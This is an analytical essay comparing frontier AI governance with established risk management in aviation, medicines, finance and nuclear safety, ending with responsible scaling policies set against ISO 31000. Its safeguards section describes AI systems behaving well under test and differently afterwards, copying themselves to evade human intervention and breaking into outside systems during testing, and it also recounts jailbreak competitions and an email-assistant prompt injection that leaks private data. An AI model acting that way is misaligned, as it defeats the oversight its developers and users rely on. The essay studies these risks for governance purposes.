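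People who want dangerous answers do not choose their questions at random, either. They keep trying until something works, then share the method. One person's discovery can lead to thousands of related failures, which a calculation that assumes independent trials does not account for.

Test questions often resemble each other too. If 30,000 prompts are close variations on 300 questions, the developer may have closer to 300 independent trials, which would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 100. Ziosi and colleagues add that small changes of wording can greatly affect results, and that testers sometimes give a model less computing power or weaker tools than later users will have. Bengio and colleagues conclude that tests can reveal dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out".

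Computer scientists knew long before frontier AI that testing had limits. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that nobody could run enough tests to confirm the failure rates required of life-critical software. By the rule above, showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. They also considered having separate teams write versions of the same program, so that one would work if another failed. That helps only if the versions fail independently, and confirming independence to the required degree takes just as much testing.

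Software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. Under their assumptions, someone who knows nothing else about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing can give it only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. They also considered other evidence, including experience with similar programs and the quality of the development process, but found it too weak to establish the highest levels of reliability.

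Aviation regulators therefore examine how software was developed instead of asking developers to prove a failure rate by testing. Under DO-178B, a standard published in 1992, developers of the most critical software had to show how they had written and checked it, and to trace each requirement through to the code and the tests. That works if someone has written down what the program should do and engineers can read the code that does it, but neither is true for most of what a general-purpose model does.

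The critics are right that the limits of testing were familiar, but the defenders can answer that the usual alternative was unavailable. For a program with a fixed job, engineers can often demonstrate a failure rate of one in 10,000, which is a modest target compared with one in a billion. For a general-purpose model, they cannot draw a proper sample to test even that target.

### A design that stays fixed

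When regulators certify an aircraft type or approve a medical device, they assess a particular design, and the manufacturer needs further approval to change it significantly. An approved AI model may not stay the same for long. Ball writes that developers adjust their models almost every week and that some researchers are working on models that learn continuously.

Users can also make a model more capable after its release, and Anderljung and colleagues list several ways to do so. A customer can train it further on specialised data, which developers call fine-tuning. A user can get better answers to hard problems by telling it to think step by step, and a programmer can connect it to a calculator or search engine. Step-by-step instructions and added tools don't change the model itself, so a regulator who compared it with the approved version would find no difference.

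Copies are harder still to control, because a developer cannot recall a file that strangers have copied the way a drug company can recall a faulty batch. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and let researchers apply for access to its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Within about a week, people had posted the weights on several websites. In March researchers at Stanford University used answers from an OpenAI model to fine-tune LLaMA into a rough imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. They took their version offline because of concerns about cost and safety, but the instructions for making it remained public.

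Regulators have already adapted to some products that change. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future modifications to an AI-enabled medical device, which lets the maker carry them out without applying again each time. Risk-management standards also call for organisations to keep monitoring and revising their assessments. These arrangements suit updates that the manufacturer makes and can describe beforehand, but they do not cover a prompting trick that a user discovers or a copy that somebody else has modified.

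Ball proposes regulating the companies that build frontier models, including their research practices and internal procedures, instead of approving each model. He calls for a "macroprudential" approach, a term from financial regulation for overseeing the stability of a whole system. Under his main proposal, which is less familiar, private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers who volunteered for oversight, and those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. But bank regulators long ago moved from approving products to supervising firms, which is the part of Ball's plan that deals with constantly changing models.

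### A product that does not work against its safeguards

Under Guide 51, manufacturers should first make the design itself safe, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. This is because a safety feature inherent in the design usually keeps working, while guards break or people remove them, and people ignore warnings.

Developers have struggled to make AI inherently safe. The closest equivalent is to remove dangerous material from the data before training. Ziosi and colleagues report evidence that this can keep a model from gaining complex knowledge, as in some areas of science, but works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Developers can also try to make a trained model "unlearn" a dangerous ability. These methods suppress the ability in most situations, but an attacker can often restore it with the right prompts or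 some further training.

People constantly attack the safeguards around AI models. In one public competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways to get around the safeguards on models from seven companies. An attacker does not need to use the model directly. Anderljung and colleagues describe an email assistant that may follow instructions hidden in an incoming message and send out the user's private data.

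Security engineers would find much of this familiar, because they have always had to deal with intelligent opponents. They consider what an attacker could do, whereas reliability engineers estimate how often a part will break. Bengio and colleagues themselves call the control of software "an old and unsolved problem", since computer worms have long been able to spread and avoid detection.

A model that tries to defeat its own safeguards would be a different kind of opponent. Bengio and colleagues warn that advanced systems might behave well during testing and differently afterwards, and that they might copy themselves to other computers to avoid human intervention. In 2024 these warnings were mainly predictions, with some support from laboratory experiments, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing.

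In probabilistic risk assessment, if two independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times, engineers can multiply the two figures to calculate that both fail together once in 10,000. But an AI system that searches for a way past the first safeguard may then search for a way past the second, so the failures are no longer independent and the calculation doesn't hold. Random tests would not reveal the problem if the system behaved differently when it recognised a test.

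Organisations have experience with insiders who work against them. Banks require two people to approve large payments, and intelligence agencies restrict what each employee can see. AI developers can adapt such rules, but the rules were designed for people, who work at human speed, fear punishment and cannot run as thousands of copies at once. The defenders' case is strongest here, and they can also claim some foresight, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* described how a machine might cooperate while it was weak and stop once it was strong. However, his warning did not provide a working safeguard, and insider security was already a developed subject when he wrote.

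### Counting the open problems

Ziosi and colleagues list 39 open problems but do not add up their classifications. One problem, how to anticipate consequences early, has no class printed beside it.

| Stage of risk management | Conflict with established frameworks | Poor implementation | Lack of scientific consensus | No class printed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
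| Identification | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Analysis | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Evaluation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mitigation | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| All stages | 18 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 39 |

Almost half the problems involve a conflict with established frameworks, and another eight await scientific answers that no older standard could supply, which seems at first to support the case for first-principles research. In the remaining twelve classified cases, people broadly agree on what to do but have not done it properly.

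But the largest class combines two very different kinds of problem. Some arise because an older technique doesn't work well for AI, as when methods like HAZOP miss complex interactions. Others arise because AI companies have chosen a different approach. Aviation regulators define acceptable risk by how severe and how likely a harm is, whereas AI companies mostly define it by what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues list the difficulty of tying these capability criteria to actual harm as a conflict with established frameworks, but a critic could fairly call the companies' approach a departure from sound practice.

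The totals also depend on how finely the paper divides each subject, so a different team could have produced different proportions from the same literature. The paper describes its list as illustrative and warns that a stage with few problems may be one that researchers do not yet understand well enough to criticise. It leaves out security and most questions of organisational oversight.

The count is more useful as evidence against extreme positions. Older frameworks can hardly be irrelevant, since Ziosi and colleagues organised 39 problems under ISO 31000's headings and found a dozen where the main need was to apply accepted practice. But those frameworks are probably not sufficient, because 29 specialists, many of whom want AI companies to adopt standard risk management, still saw many conflicts with it.

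### Is AI a normal technology?

All these arguments start from the premise that frontier AI is unusual. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject that premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people should stop thinking of AI as something like a separate species, and they offer this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

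Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. They argue that safety-critical industries lag decades behind what the technology can do because institutions and regulation limit the speed of adoption. In slides about their essay, Narayanan emphasised the gap between models and products and argued that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful.

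In the version published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient to many kinds of catastrophe. They argue that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell notes that their argument does not count against laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

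Other writers have challenged the idea that slow adoption would make AI a normal technology. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by a group of forecasters, disputes six of the essay's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it the right goals. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, concedes that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

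Evidence from 2026 goes against Narayanan and Kapoor on capability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with 50% success, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Models can improve quickly on tests while the economy changes slowly, so this evidence alone does not refute their essay.

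One of its predictions is easier to check because the test doesn't depend on how quickly companies adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. An experiment comparing AI with professional persuaders could prove them wrong.

There is less evidence on adoption. Ziosi and colleagues report that data on where and how organisations use frontier models are limited, and that researchers often have to assemble them from surveys and voluntary reports. Until developers disclose more, it will be hard to tell how slowly the technology is spreading through safety-critical industries.

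Slow adoption could make some of the older methods workable. If hospitals and power companies take decades to rely on frontier AI, engineers will have time to collect failure data and learn which safeguards keep working, much as they did with electricity. This helps less with dangers that do not depend on wide adoption. Criminals can misuse a model before hospitals adopt it, and a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on this internal use than about public releases.

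## Which of the institutional problems were already familiar?

Scholars of regulation would recognise the problem outsiders face when they do not know how a company uses its own most advanced systems. Critics of first-principles research can accept that frontier AI strains some engineering methods and still argue that AI governance researchers had decades of work on institutions to draw on.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies the social effects of data and AI, argued this at length in *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing for the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park. The briefing matches kinds of AI harm with rules from other industries. For example, criminals misuse banks, so banks must monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. The briefing says that its list is not an assessment of how well the rules work.

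A year later, in *New rules?*, a longer study for the same institute, Davies and Smakman (2024) wrote that policy debates about AI typically "start from first principles" instead of drawing on earlier attempts at regulation. They named five features that make AI hard to regulate: complexity, unpredictability, constant change, opacity, and uncertainty about its effects. They argued that none is unique to AI, which they compared with medicines, finance and carbon emissions.

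### Regulators who know less than the firms

The economists David Baron and Roger Myerson published a standard model of this problem in 1982. In a simplified version, a regulator wants 100 units from a monopolist whose costs are £6 or £10 a unit, and only the firm knows which. If the regulator pays £10, a firm with low costs makes £400 by claiming to have high ones. If the regulator pays £6, a firm with high costs shuts down.

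The regulator can do better by offering a choice. A firm that says its costs are high may sell only 50 units at £10, and a firm that says they are low may sell all 100 at £8. A low-cost firm now makes £200 whether it lies or not, so it has no reason to lie. But the regulator still overpays a low-cost firm by £200, and if costs are high, the public gets half as many units. Baron and Myerson found that, in general, a regulator can get a firm to reveal what it knows only by accepting losses like these.

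A developer that tells a government how much a safeguard would cost, or how long it would delay a model, is in much the same position as the monopolist. In 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the British government relied largely on industry for its understanding of AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier developers as often highly opaque about their safety practices, tests and internal governance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outsiders had done little to check whether developers follow their own safety policies, and that no standardised external audits existed.

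Regulators in other industries deal with this through legal powers to demand documents and budgets that let them employ enough specialists to read them. In 2022 Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had about 1,270 staff and a budget of roughly £140 million, and the country's nuclear regulator had 671 staff and £90 million. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares these figures with the £100 million that the government had committed over 18 months to its Frontier AI Taskforce. The comparison is a little unfair, because the taskforce did research and had no industry to inspect, but it gives an idea of the scale.

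One part of the problem is less familiar. Baron and Myerson assumed that the firm knows its own costs, but AI developers often do not know what their models can do. A regulator that can demand documents learns only what the company has already found out. Drug regulators already deal with this by requiring companies to run trials to find out what neither side knows.

### Regulators who come to serve the industry

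In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that raises prices slightly for millions of customers can make a few firms a lot of money, so the firms lobby for it and the customers hardly notice. He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

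Later scholars thought people had become too quick to allege capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss asked anyone making the charge to say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry worked to bring this about.

Davies and Smakman describe several pressures towards capture in British medicines regulation. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) gets most of its money from industry, and the government has cut its public funding. Drug companies can also offer its staff higher pay. A 2021 law gave the regulator the explicit aim of creating favourable conditions for the industry, and some of the experts they interviewed thought the MHRA had begun to put companies' needs ahead of patients' safety. Much of this evidence comes from interviews and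 would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, partly because patients also want new drugs quickly.

The same pressures exist in AI, and some are probably stronger. A few companies control most of the computing power and data, and governments compete with them for specialists. Employees of some of these companies also helped write the 2023 proposal for licensing frontier AI. Their involvement is not regulatory capture by itself, since they knew things that outsiders did not, but the older literature gives good reasons to check such proposals for rules that large firms can afford and small ones cannot.

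Mature regulatory systems try to limit capture by dividing up decisions. The MHRA decides whether a drug is safe and effective, and a separate body decides whether the National Health Service should pay for it, so a company that wins over one still has to convince the other. But Davies and Smakman report that some people think small, specialised financial regulators are easier to capture than large ones.

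### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, governments can easily change how it develops, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

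Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse and to look actively for signs that they were wrong, rather than to wait.

Both sides of the dilemma appeared in the 2023 debate. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that Britain should not "rush to regulate" something it did not yet fully understand. Davies and Smakman reply that governments often need regulation to gather evidence, because companies have little reason to volunteer it. A government that waits to understand AI before regulating it may therefore still not understand it by the time the technology is hard to change.

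Their model is Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which set a long-term target, five-year limits on emissions and an expert committee to report on progress. The original target was to cut emissions by 80 percent from 1990 levels by 2050, and Parliament later raised it to 100 percent without replacing the system. This is close to what Collingridge recommended. But the Act's targets are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide, and there is no agreed unit for the danger from AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself pointed out in 2023 that climate institutions rest on a scientific consensus about the danger, which AI governance lacks.

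Governments can also save time by using laws they already have. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI* (Corrigan and Daniels, 2024), a Council on Foreign Relations article, argues that most American agencies could regulate AI in their own fields without new powers. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, must set minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines and propellers, whether or not the aircraft contains AI. The article also argues that it is easier to teach experts in many industries how AI works than to teach AI experts about every industry.

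Corrigan and Daniels accept that agencies would have to overhaul their testing standards and hire more technical staff, and that some uses of AI probably fall outside every agency's remit. Their argument is convincing for AI installed in an aircraft or a hospital. It applies less well to the training of a general-purpose model, which happens before the model belongs to any industry.

Collingridge's advice applies to models whose weights are published. Developers cannot recall weights after publishing them, so someone following the advice in his 1980 book could have concluded that they should offer a model online for some time before publishing its weights.

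### Accidents that organisations produce

Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* Dafoe cited in his research agenda, concluded from his study of complex systems that some of them, including nuclear power, were not worth the risk and that societies should give them up. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more hopeful. She treats safety as a matter of control, and argues that an accident happens when the people and machines in charge of a process fail to keep it within safe limits. A fatal accident can happen even when every part works as its designers intended.

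*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's ideas to AI. In Leveson's account, a human or machine that controls a process needs a goal that includes safety, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an accurate model of the process. Analysts can ask which of these was missing. They can also look for four kinds of unsafe control: a wrong action, a missing action, an action at the wrong time, and an action that lasts too long or stops too soon.

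Dobbe's example is a crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla using its Autopilot feature drove into a lorry that was crossing the highway. The driver, Joshua Brown, died. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, examined the system's design. It found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a crossing lorry, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods, even though they were supposed to be the safeguard.

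The Dutch tax authority used a system that classified families by their supposed risk of fraud, and officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that a proper analysis would have considered what happens to a wrongly classified family, and so would have led the designers to require a working way to appeal. With a more accurate model, officials might have accused fewer families, but those accused would still have had little protection.

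Dobbe and Inioluwa Deborah Raji criticized reasoning from first principles more directly in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which dates from 2020. They examined real failures of AI systems and found that many problems arise when people specify, build, integrate and maintain a system, stages that AI safety research often neglects. They concluded that researchers should use real cases to check which safety problems matter, because speculative models can represent a problem only to a limited extent.

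This is good advice for systems that already exist, but it gives no guidance on a danger that has not yet produced any cases. Most of Dobbe's examples also involve a system with one job, such as steering a car or choosing whom to investigate. The organisational part of the argument applies better to advanced AI, because frontier developers are organisations too. Kierans and colleagues describe research finding that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japanese nuclear governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while everyone followed formal procedures. They worry that AI companies could do the same with systems they use only internally.

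The literature is specific enough to expose gaps in what companies do. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared five developers' safety policies with international standards on managing risk. The standards make top management responsible for risk, have a separate body oversee management, and require enough staff and money for the work. Companies usually named someone responsible, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, but most were vague or silent about resources. But several companies promised channels for reporting serious incidents, or tests by outsiders, which the general standards seldom cover.

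### How Britain approves a medicine

Drug approval is the comparison people most often suggest for AI. *Safe before sale* (2023), a long paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, examines what overseers of general-purpose models could learn from American drug regulators. The British system, which Davies and Smakman describe in detail, shows how the four problems look in an industry that has worked on them for more than half a century.

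The company produces the evidence by testing a new drug in at least three phases, starting with a few healthy volunteers and ending with many patients. Before each phase it decides what it will measure, such as deaths or tumour size, and the drug generally moves to the next phase only if the results meet a threshold set in advance. The company then sends the MHRA a dossier with the trial results and details of how it makes the drug. If the active substance is new, the MHRA consults the Commission on Human Medicines, an independent panel of medical experts.

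The company also pays the assessor through fees, which spares taxpayers but has the drawbacks already described. The MHRA is under pressure to decide as quickly as regulators abroad. Davies and Smakman cite a finding that about two-thirds of drugs given accelerated review do no better than existing treatments, and that these drugs have more safety problems and more withdrawals.

Approval cannot rule out rare harms. If none of the 3,000 patients who take a drug develops liver failure, the true rate could still plausibly be almost one in 1,000, or almost 1,000 cases among a million patients. The MHRA therefore collects reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients through its Yellow Card scheme. A black triangle on the packet marks new substances for closer monitoring, usually for five years.

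Nobody has to send in a Yellow Card, and the MHRA may not know how many people took the drug. In 2001 Stephen Evans and colleagues, some of them at the British regulator of the time, published a simple way round this. They compared the share of a drug's reports that mention some reaction with the share among reports about all other drugs. Suppose 25 of 500 reports about a new drug mention liver damage, against 1,000 of 100,000 reports about the rest:

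(25 / 500) ÷ (1,000 / 100,000) = 5

Liver damage makes up five times its usual share of reports about the drug. This gives the regulator, the MHRA, a reason to investigate, although publicity can produce the same pattern. If the investigation goes against the company, the MHRA can revoke its permission to sell the drug.

A large enough disaster can also change the law. British doctors prescribed the sedative thalidomide from 1958 to 1961, and it caused severe birth defects. Parliament responded with the Medicines Act of 1968, which required much more rigorous testing.

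| Part of the system | Could AI regulators use it? |
|---|---|
| The company must show that a product is safe before selling it | Yes, as a legal rule, though someone must decide what counts as showing it |
| The regulator sees the test results, including the bad ones | Yes, unchanged |
| Independent experts give a second opinion | Yes, if enough of them have no ties to the developers |
| Trials measure fixed outcomes in patients with a particular disease | For an AI product with one use, after some adaptation; not for a general-purpose model |
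| Industry pays through fees | Yes, along with the risk of capture |
| The regulator compares voluntary reports of harm | Yes, if people can tell which model a product contains |
| The regulator withdraws a dangerous product | For a model on the developer's computers; not for published weights |

The rows that carry over mostly concern the parties' obligations to one another. The trials carry over only partly because general-purpose models have no single use, and the recall carries over only partly because the models are easy to copy. The comparison of reports is the most interesting case, because AI incident databases also depend on volunteers and rarely show how many people used a system. Drug regulators had a usable statistical method for handling such reports long before anyone built an incident database for frontier AI.

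Anyone who borrows a method also takes on its assumptions, which Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, calls "policy baggage". In her account, regulators who treat harms as risks usually assume that people will adopt the technology and try to fix it, without asking whether people should use it at all. This approach works best on harms that people can count. It can make political choices look technical, and it seldom compensates the injured. The Medicines Act doesn't take adoption for granted, since the regulator can refuse a drug. Many of the AI laws and proposals that Kaminski studied are much less strict, so the critics need to say which older system they want to copy.

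### Does a familiar problem come with a solution?

Defenders can accept almost all of this and still object that recognising a problem as familiar does not provide a remedy. Aviation, which critics often cite, gives this objection some support. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Late in development, Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software more power to push the plane's nose down, and some of the responsible FAA officials did not know. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Even in an industry with a century of experience, the regulator knew less than the firm, depended on the firm's staff, and missed a danger that had grown out of decisions across a large organisation.

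Other remedies have worked. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. After the last of these, the *Thresher*, sank with 129 people aboard, the Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE. It divides authority among managers who run the building work, engineers who set the technical requirements, and a separate group that checks compliance, so that none can waive a safety rule alone. The Navy has never lost a submarine certified under the programme. Leveson wrote a chapter on SUBSAFE as an example of success, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons AI developers have yet to learn from disasters, cites that chapter.

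An AI company could divide authority in the same way now, but it could not expect the same safety record. SUBSAFE covers only whether the hull keeps water out and whether the submarine can recover from flooding, and engineers know what flooding is and what causes it. The defenders' objection is therefore right about capture, for which nobody has a dependable solution, but much weaker about how to divide responsibility inside a company. It is also an odd argument for starting afresh, since first-principles researchers had no better solution to capture.

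Defenders also point out that historical precedents support conflicting approaches to governance. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, it may suit an international system like the nuclear one. If the risks are minimal, light governance like that of the internet may be enough. If AI is dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer suggests looking to genetic engineering, and warns against copying what governments did about encryption.

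These recommendations conflict only if AI has to resemble one technology in every respect. Vermeer makes each depend on facts about AI, and different models may call for different treatment. But somebody has to establish those facts, including how dangerous a model is and whether inspectors can monitor its hardware, which is the kind of work first-principles researchers set out to do. The study therefore supports using both knowledge of earlier technologies and first-principles research. It also compares whole technologies, while most of the critics' case is about relations between regulators and firms, which can be similar in industries with very different products.

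The last objection is that sector regulators succeeded only after decades of accidents, and there may not be time to learn that way with AI. Davies and Smakman's own history largely supports this. Parliament tightened drug law after thalidomide. British banks largely regulated themselves until 1979, and regulation stayed light until the financial crisis of 2007–8. The critics can answer that studying other people's accidents helps to avoid repeating them, just as a country setting up a drug regulator today can learn from thalidomide without suffering a similar disaster.

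Lawmakers have sometimes acted before a disaster. The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, before the country's first full-scale nuclear power station had started up. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the Act capped what the industry would have to pay after an accident at the amount of insurance available, so that victims would get some compensation quickly. The cap did not limit the damage an accident could do. Congress could legislate this early because physicists had worked out from the properties of a reactor what might go wrong. Governments that want rules for AI before a disaster need the same kind of forecast, and the record of older industries can supply only part of it.

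## Did developers' safety policies improve on standard risk management?

AI companies have used such forecasts to write safety rules for themselves. A *frontier safety policy* is a developer's published statement of which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), where "scaling" means training models with more data and computing power. Other industries already had a standard procedure for managing risk, so these policies allow an unusually direct comparison between a method designed for AI and an older one.

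### From capability threshold to pause

ARC Evals, a research group that later became METR, published the general design in the same month. A developer first chooses *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which it will need stronger safeguards. It decides what those safeguards are and how it will test for the ability, so that it has warning before a model becomes dangerous. If a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer stops releasing it, and if necessary stops training more capable models, until the safeguards are in place. The developer also explains how outsiders can check that it has kept these commitments.

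Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-3 covered models that might give real help to someone making a biological weapon. For these models, Anthropic aimed for security good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at considerable expense. It left ASL-4 largely undefined but promised to define it, with the board's approval, before training any model beyond ASL-3.

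Under a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff make a preliminary assessment of a new model, then a comprehensive one if the first gives cause for concern. The company then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff assess the safeguards, and Anthropic either proceeds or restricts deployment and further scaling, depending on the result.

### The ISO 31000 cycle

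ISO 31000 is a set of risk management guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization that any organisation can use. The organisation first sets its risk criteria, which define how much and what kind of risk it will accept and how it will measure that risk. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how serious each possibility is, and compares the results with the criteria. If a risk is too high, the organisation treats it by removing the source, making the harm less likely or less severe, or giving up the activity. It keeps monitoring the risks and reports on them to the people they affect.

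Siméon Campos compared developers' safety policies with standard risk management in October 2023. He had spent about ten months working on AI standards in European and international bodies, alongside risk specialists from industries such as cars and medical devices. He had also been studying nuclear safety.

| Part of the ARC Evals design | Nearest step in ISO 31000 | What Campos thought was missing |
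|---|---|---|
| Limits: which abilities would make further scaling unsafe | Setting risk criteria | How likely and how severe a harm the developer will accept |
| Protections and evaluation: which safeguards are needed, and how to spot danger early | Risk analysis and evaluation | A systematic search for risks and an estimate of their size |
| Response: pausing if the safeguards are not ready | Risk treatment | A reason to think the safeguards reduce the risk enough |
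| Accountability: letting outsiders check | Monitoring, recording and reporting | Telling the people exposed to the risk before they are exposed |

Campos's main complaint concerned the first row. Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own outside the company's control. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and that if a model did survive this way, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or just been unlucky.

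Campos also objected that the policies began with a short list of known dangers and had no process for finding others, citing Chernobyl, where engineers had not thought the accident possible. He also criticised an exception that ARC Evals had offered as an option and Anthropic had adopted in a weaker form. It let a developer go ahead with a dangerous model if it believed that less careful rivals would otherwise build one first, although the developer would have to justify this to its board, its staff and the government. Campos called this the "white knight clause" and doubted that any AI company saw itself as one of the less careful ones.

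ISO 31000 alone would not have solved all of this. Campos admitted that specialists in medical devices considered the standard extremely weak. It leaves organisations to set their own criteria, so a company could accept a large risk to the public and still follow the guidelines. It even lists taking more risk to pursue an opportunity as a legitimate way to treat risk. The strict limits he admired came from nuclear and aviation regulators, who set the numbers that ISO 31000 does not specify.

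### One threshold, two methods

ARC Evals suggested a threshold for biological weapons. A model would cross it if it enabled most people with any life sciences degree to do as well at developing such a weapon as people with specialised doctorates can without the model.

Suppose that in a test the model brings 30 percent of graduates up to the specialists' level. That is less than a majority, so the model has not crossed the threshold, and the developer can decide from the test result alone to carry on without the stronger safeguards. Campos asked why the threshold should be a majority, and whether it would be acceptable for 10 percent of graduates to gain the ability.

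To answer that under ISO 31000, the developer has to say how much risk is acceptable. Let the limit *T* be a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the model enables an attack killing more than 1,000 people. The added risk each year is then roughly

*R* = *N* × *c* × *h* × (1 − *s*)

where *N* is the number of graduates who seriously try to use the model for an attack each year, *c* is the share of graduates it raises to specialist level, *h* is the chance that an attempt at that level kills so many people, and *s* is the share of attempts that the safeguards stop.

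Suppose *N* is 2 and *h* is 1 in 1,000. With *c* at 30 percent and no safeguards, the risk is 6 in 10,000, six times the limit, even though the model is below the capability threshold. At 10 percent, the risk is still twice the limit. At 50 percent, about where ARC Evals set the threshold, it is ten times the limit, so the safeguards would have to stop at least nine in ten attempts.

The second method therefore shows what the threshold is for and how good the safeguards must be. But every number in it except *c* is invented, and nobody has good evidence for the real values. If *h* were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the model that helps 30 percent of graduates would be within the limit without any safeguards. A developer that wanted to release the model could easily find an expert who preferred the lower figure.

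### Acting without an agreed probability

Supporters of the policies thought that arguing over such figures would delay useful action. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals, thought that people with very different estimates of the danger could accept the policies. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely can still agree that a company should improve its security if a model turns out to be able to help make weapons. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, later described the policies as "if-then" commitments.

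Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's policy, added that companies and governments are more willing to promise restrictions on future models than to give up something they already have. He thought researchers could reliably test for dangerous abilities by giving a model extra training to bring them out. Nobody yet knew how to show that a model capable of taking over was safe, so he wanted policies to include an explicit placeholder for that test, to be filled in later. Both men hoped governments would turn the policies into law, and Christiano wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

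This is a strong argument for triggers based on capabilities, but a much weaker reason not to state an acceptable level of risk. Christiano himself estimated a well over 90 percent chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. He also thought that a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold, and conceded that it was reasonable to object to calling a remaining 1 percent risk of extinction "responsible". Anthropic could have published estimates like these with a warning that they were rough.

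Rough numbers can mislead, as the overconfident estimates in Rasmussen's reactor study had shown. Campos's own figures were not much more reliable, because they came from an informal poll. He asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year, and some answers were as high as 5 percent. He proposed replacing the poll with a public assessment by independently chosen experts.

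The supporters' reply also does not justify omitting a search for unknown risks, because a developer can look for new dangers without estimating their probability.

### The critics adopt thresholds

Anthropic moved some way towards its critics in October 2024, when it published the first major revision of its policy. In the announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, it said the changes drew partly on risk management in other high-consequence industries.

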